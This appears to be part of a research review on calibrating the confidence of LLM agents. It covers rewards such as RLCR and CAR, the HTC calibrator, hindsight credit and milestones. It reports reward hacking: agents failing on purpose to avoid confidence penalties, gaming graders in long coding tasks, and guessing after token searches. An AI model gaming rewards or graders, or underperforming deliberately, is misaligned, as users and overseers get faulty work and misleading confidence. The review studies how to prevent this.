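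Hathidara also tried six reward formulas on WebShop and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to tell apart. AUROC measures only how well an agent ranks its chances of success, so these results don't show that all six formulas produce calibrated confidence. One formula penalised the absolute gap between confidence and outcome rather than its square. Under that rule, an agent with a 60% chance of success does best by saying 100%, though it can still rank its chances fairly well.

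After training, the live ALFWorld agents were better at recognising hard tasks at the first step, before they had seen the result of any action. Their AUROC at that step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the upper ends of the intervals allowed a gain of at most about 0.06. In TextWorld the same comparison showed a gain of 0.07, but the trained agent's AUROC was only 0.51, about the same as the formatting control's.

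The training labels help explain why the agent learned to judge how hard a task is, but not which attempts at it are going well. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step teaches the agent to be less confident about that task from the start. Only tasks with both successful and failed attempts can teach it to tell a good attempt from a bad one. An agent that can only judge difficulty could ask for help before starting a hard task, but it couldn't tell a user which of two attempts at that task to abandon.

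These results come from small models in text-based simulations, with one training run for each version of the reward. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar but statistically insignificant gain in AUROC, from 0.70 to 0.73. Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time.

### Training accuracy and confidence together

Xuan and colleagues applied the RLCR reward to agents that search for information before answering. Their framework, Calibration Agentic RL (CAR), grades only the confidence in the final answer. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

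| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| RLCR with a third of the confidence penalty | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Separate ranges for right and wrong answers | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With the plain RLCR reward, the agent became much better calibrated but gave only half as many right answers. Xuan and colleagues see this as reward hacking, earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the agent can avoid a penalty by failing on purpose.

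This is consistent with the proof that RLCR rewards accuracy, because the proof assumes that the agent states the right confidence. An attempt then earns *p*² on average, which is more than the 0 it could get by failing on purpose. But if the agent says 90% when its chance is 40%, it expects 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 and would do better by failing on purpose. This happens whenever its stated confidence is more than twice its real chance, and untrained search agents are often that overconfident. A 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on Natural Questions under RLCR but lost 16 percentage points on a set of unfamiliar questions.

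The last reward in the table removes the overlap. A right answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *q*)²], which is at least 1, and a wrong answer earns −β₂*q*², which is at most 0. If the two weights are equal, the agent still maximizes its average reward by reporting its true probability of being right. With both weights set to 1, an agent that honestly reports a 20% chance of being right earns 0.24 on average, compared with 0.04 under RLCR, so it has a much stronger incentive to try.

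The improvement carried over to unfamiliar factual questions, where the small model's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19. With the same reward, the code-running mathematics agent's ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024 problems. The researchers used only models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters and left tasks with more delayed feedback to future work.

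### A separate calibrator

An agent's developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to estimate whether it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues did this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). When an attempt ends, HTC calculates 48 features, mostly from the token probabilities. The features include how the probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and how they look at the first and last steps. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the features into an estimated probability that the attempt succeeded.

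HTC needs far less data than retraining an agent. Zhang and colleagues found it more accurate and more consistent than neural networks on 100 to 400 labelled attempts at simple factual questions. Compared with the agent's stated confidence, a version of HTC that dropped uninformative features reduced ECE from 0.45 to 0.10 on graduate-level science questions and from 0.66 to 0.03 on HLE. It raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71 on the science questions but only from 0.61 to 0.64 on HLE, so most of the improvement on HLE again came from learning the base rate.

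The next table compares calibrators fitted to other benchmarks with calibrators fitted directly to the benchmark in question.

| Fitted to | Tested on | ECE | ECE if fitted directly | AUROC | AUROC if fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | GPQA (science) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | HLE (expert questions) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
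| Seven benchmarks | GAIA (assistant tasks) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On HLE, the calibrator fitted to another benchmark ranked attempts as well as one fitted to HLE. But its probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points, probably because it still predicted success about as often as on the original benchmark. A user who applies a calibrator to a new kind of task may therefore need some labelled outcomes from that task to correct the overall level of its probabilities.

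*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested HTC on three small coding models that worked for up to ten turns. HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. A predictor that used the model's internal activations from when it chose its actions did better in eight of nine comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The activations therefore contained information about success that HTC did not capture. Like token probabilities, activations are unavailable for many commercial models.

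### Giving single steps their own credit

Hathidara's method, CAR and HTC all learn from final outcomes. Other researchers want to know which steps led to the outcome, mainly to train more capable agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem published between January 2024 and July 2026. Standard GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so if a wrong tool call on the third turn makes an attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Some agents trained this way end up repeating the same action.

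Several methods in the survey give each turn its own reward. AgentPRM uses temporal-difference learning to train a second model that estimates the value of each turn, because measuring that value by replaying real tool calls would take a lot of resources. SWEET-RL gives its second model, but not the agent, the correct answer during training. Another approach checks the turns that produce something testable, such as code or a database query, and has a language model judge the rest.

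Hindsight credit is assigned after an attempt ends, based on how much more likely an earlier action becomes once the attempt is known to have succeeded. Suppose an agent looking for a mug opens one particular cupboard in 25% of its attempts, but in 75% of its successful ones. The ratio is 3, so opening the cupboard deserves credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced this method for language-model agents. The method originally required an extra model, or an extra run of the agent's own model, to estimate the probabilities.

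Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a shortcut for tasks in which an action always has the same effect. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | next situation) / P(success | current situation).

If opening the cupboard raises the agent's chance of success from 20% to 60%, the ratio is again 3. The step's credit is the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 1.1. A step that lowers the chance from 60% to 30% gets −0.7, even if the attempt later succeeds. Zhu and colleagues estimate these chances by pooling a group of attempts and merging identical situations. On ALFWorld, their method's success rate was up to 24.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's.

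Some methods also use hindsight to decide where to explore. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses it to choose the points where an agent should try alternative actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) starts new branches with actions that worked in other attempts.

### Better credit and calibration

GraphHCA assigns credit by estimating the chance of success in each situation, which is also what a calibrated agent should state. But training uses this estimate to improve the agent's actions and doesn't teach the agent to report it. The estimate also shrinks as the path to the goal gets longer. If each step multiplies it by 0.95, a situation where success is certain but ten steps away gets a value of 0.60. This shrinking helps the agent find short routes, but 0.60 would be a badly underconfident forecast.

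The main reported gains from these methods are in task success and efficiency. Higher success alone, whether it comes from training or a better search tool, can make an agent look better calibrated, even if its confidence still doesn't help users tell which results to trust. Ordinary training made Damani and colleagues' model more accurate on HotpotQA but worsened its calibration on other benchmarks.

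Some evidence suggests that the way an algorithm calculates credit affects confidence even when the reward already includes confidence. In one of Hathidara's WebShop experiments, GRPO compared each response with the average of its whole group and reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs. A variant that compared each response with the average of the others reached 0.80 and 0.88. AUROC measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, not calibration, and the experiment varied credit only among whole responses. A direct test of step-level credit would give two agents the same confidence reward, add credit for single steps to only one, and compare their calibration at equal success rates.

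### Milestones as early feedback

Milestones give an agent feedback before a long task ends. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends them because agents often get stuck in loops or pursue the wrong intermediate goal. A coding agent, for example, might earn part of its reward when the program compiles and more when it passes its tests.

Choosing good milestones is difficult. In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for them automatically by comparing the success rate of attempts that reached a given situation with the overall success rate. For example, if half of all attempts succeed but three quarters of those that found the mug succeed, finding the mug is a candidate milestone. They found that rewarding every candidate equally could produce misleading credit, because successful attempts also pass through situations that contribute nothing.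 Giving more weight to candidates with stronger evidence helped, as did comparing different actions from the same situation. But like the methods that redistribute a final reward, this one can only be applied after attempts have finished.

Milestones that a designer chooses in advance provide faster feedback, but an agent can be calibrated about a milestone and badly wrong about the real outcome. Suppose an agent's code passes its tests 80% of the time, 60% of the passing code still works a month later, and code that fails the tests never works. The true success rate is then 48%. An agent trained on test results would learn to say 80%, which is calibrated for the tests but 32 points too high for the outcome the user cares about. If more training raises the pass rate to 95% but only 45% of the passing code still works after a month, the true success rate falls to about 43% while the agent's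 confidence rises.

The second case can happen when an agent learns to satisfy the grader. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a small area to collect items repeatedly and never finished the race. It warns that frequent rewards can similarly teach a language model to imitate the style of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), agents that have to use a search tool sometimes run a search and then guess the answer anyway. Rewarding only the final result also leaves the agent free to take shortcuts along the way.

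Long tasks give agents more opportunities to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, notes that agents have hours to look for weaknesses in the grader. Attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, but none of them earned a reward.

Designers can discourage cheating by changing how they combine step rewards. If an agent's reward is the sum of its step scores, it can raise the total by adding easy, useless steps. PURE, a method in Chenchen Zhang's survey, scores a partial solution by its worst remaining step, so padding doesn't help. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a system that rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. The model searched too much without that condition and too little when it received only a final reward. But the condition also delays any reward for searching until the final result is known.

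A calibration reward doesn't protect against a bad grader. If an agent has found a reliable way to get faulty work past the grader, the Brier term rewards it for confidently predicting that it will pass. That confidence would then make the faulty work more convincing to a user.

A small number of real outcomes can reveal a large error of this kind. In the coding example, once about ten programs have been in use for a month, the standard error is down to 16 points, half the 32-point gap. Developers could train on test results and use these later outcomes to correct the agent's stated confidence. They would have to repeat the check as training continues, because the agent may find new ways to pass the tests with code that doesn't last.
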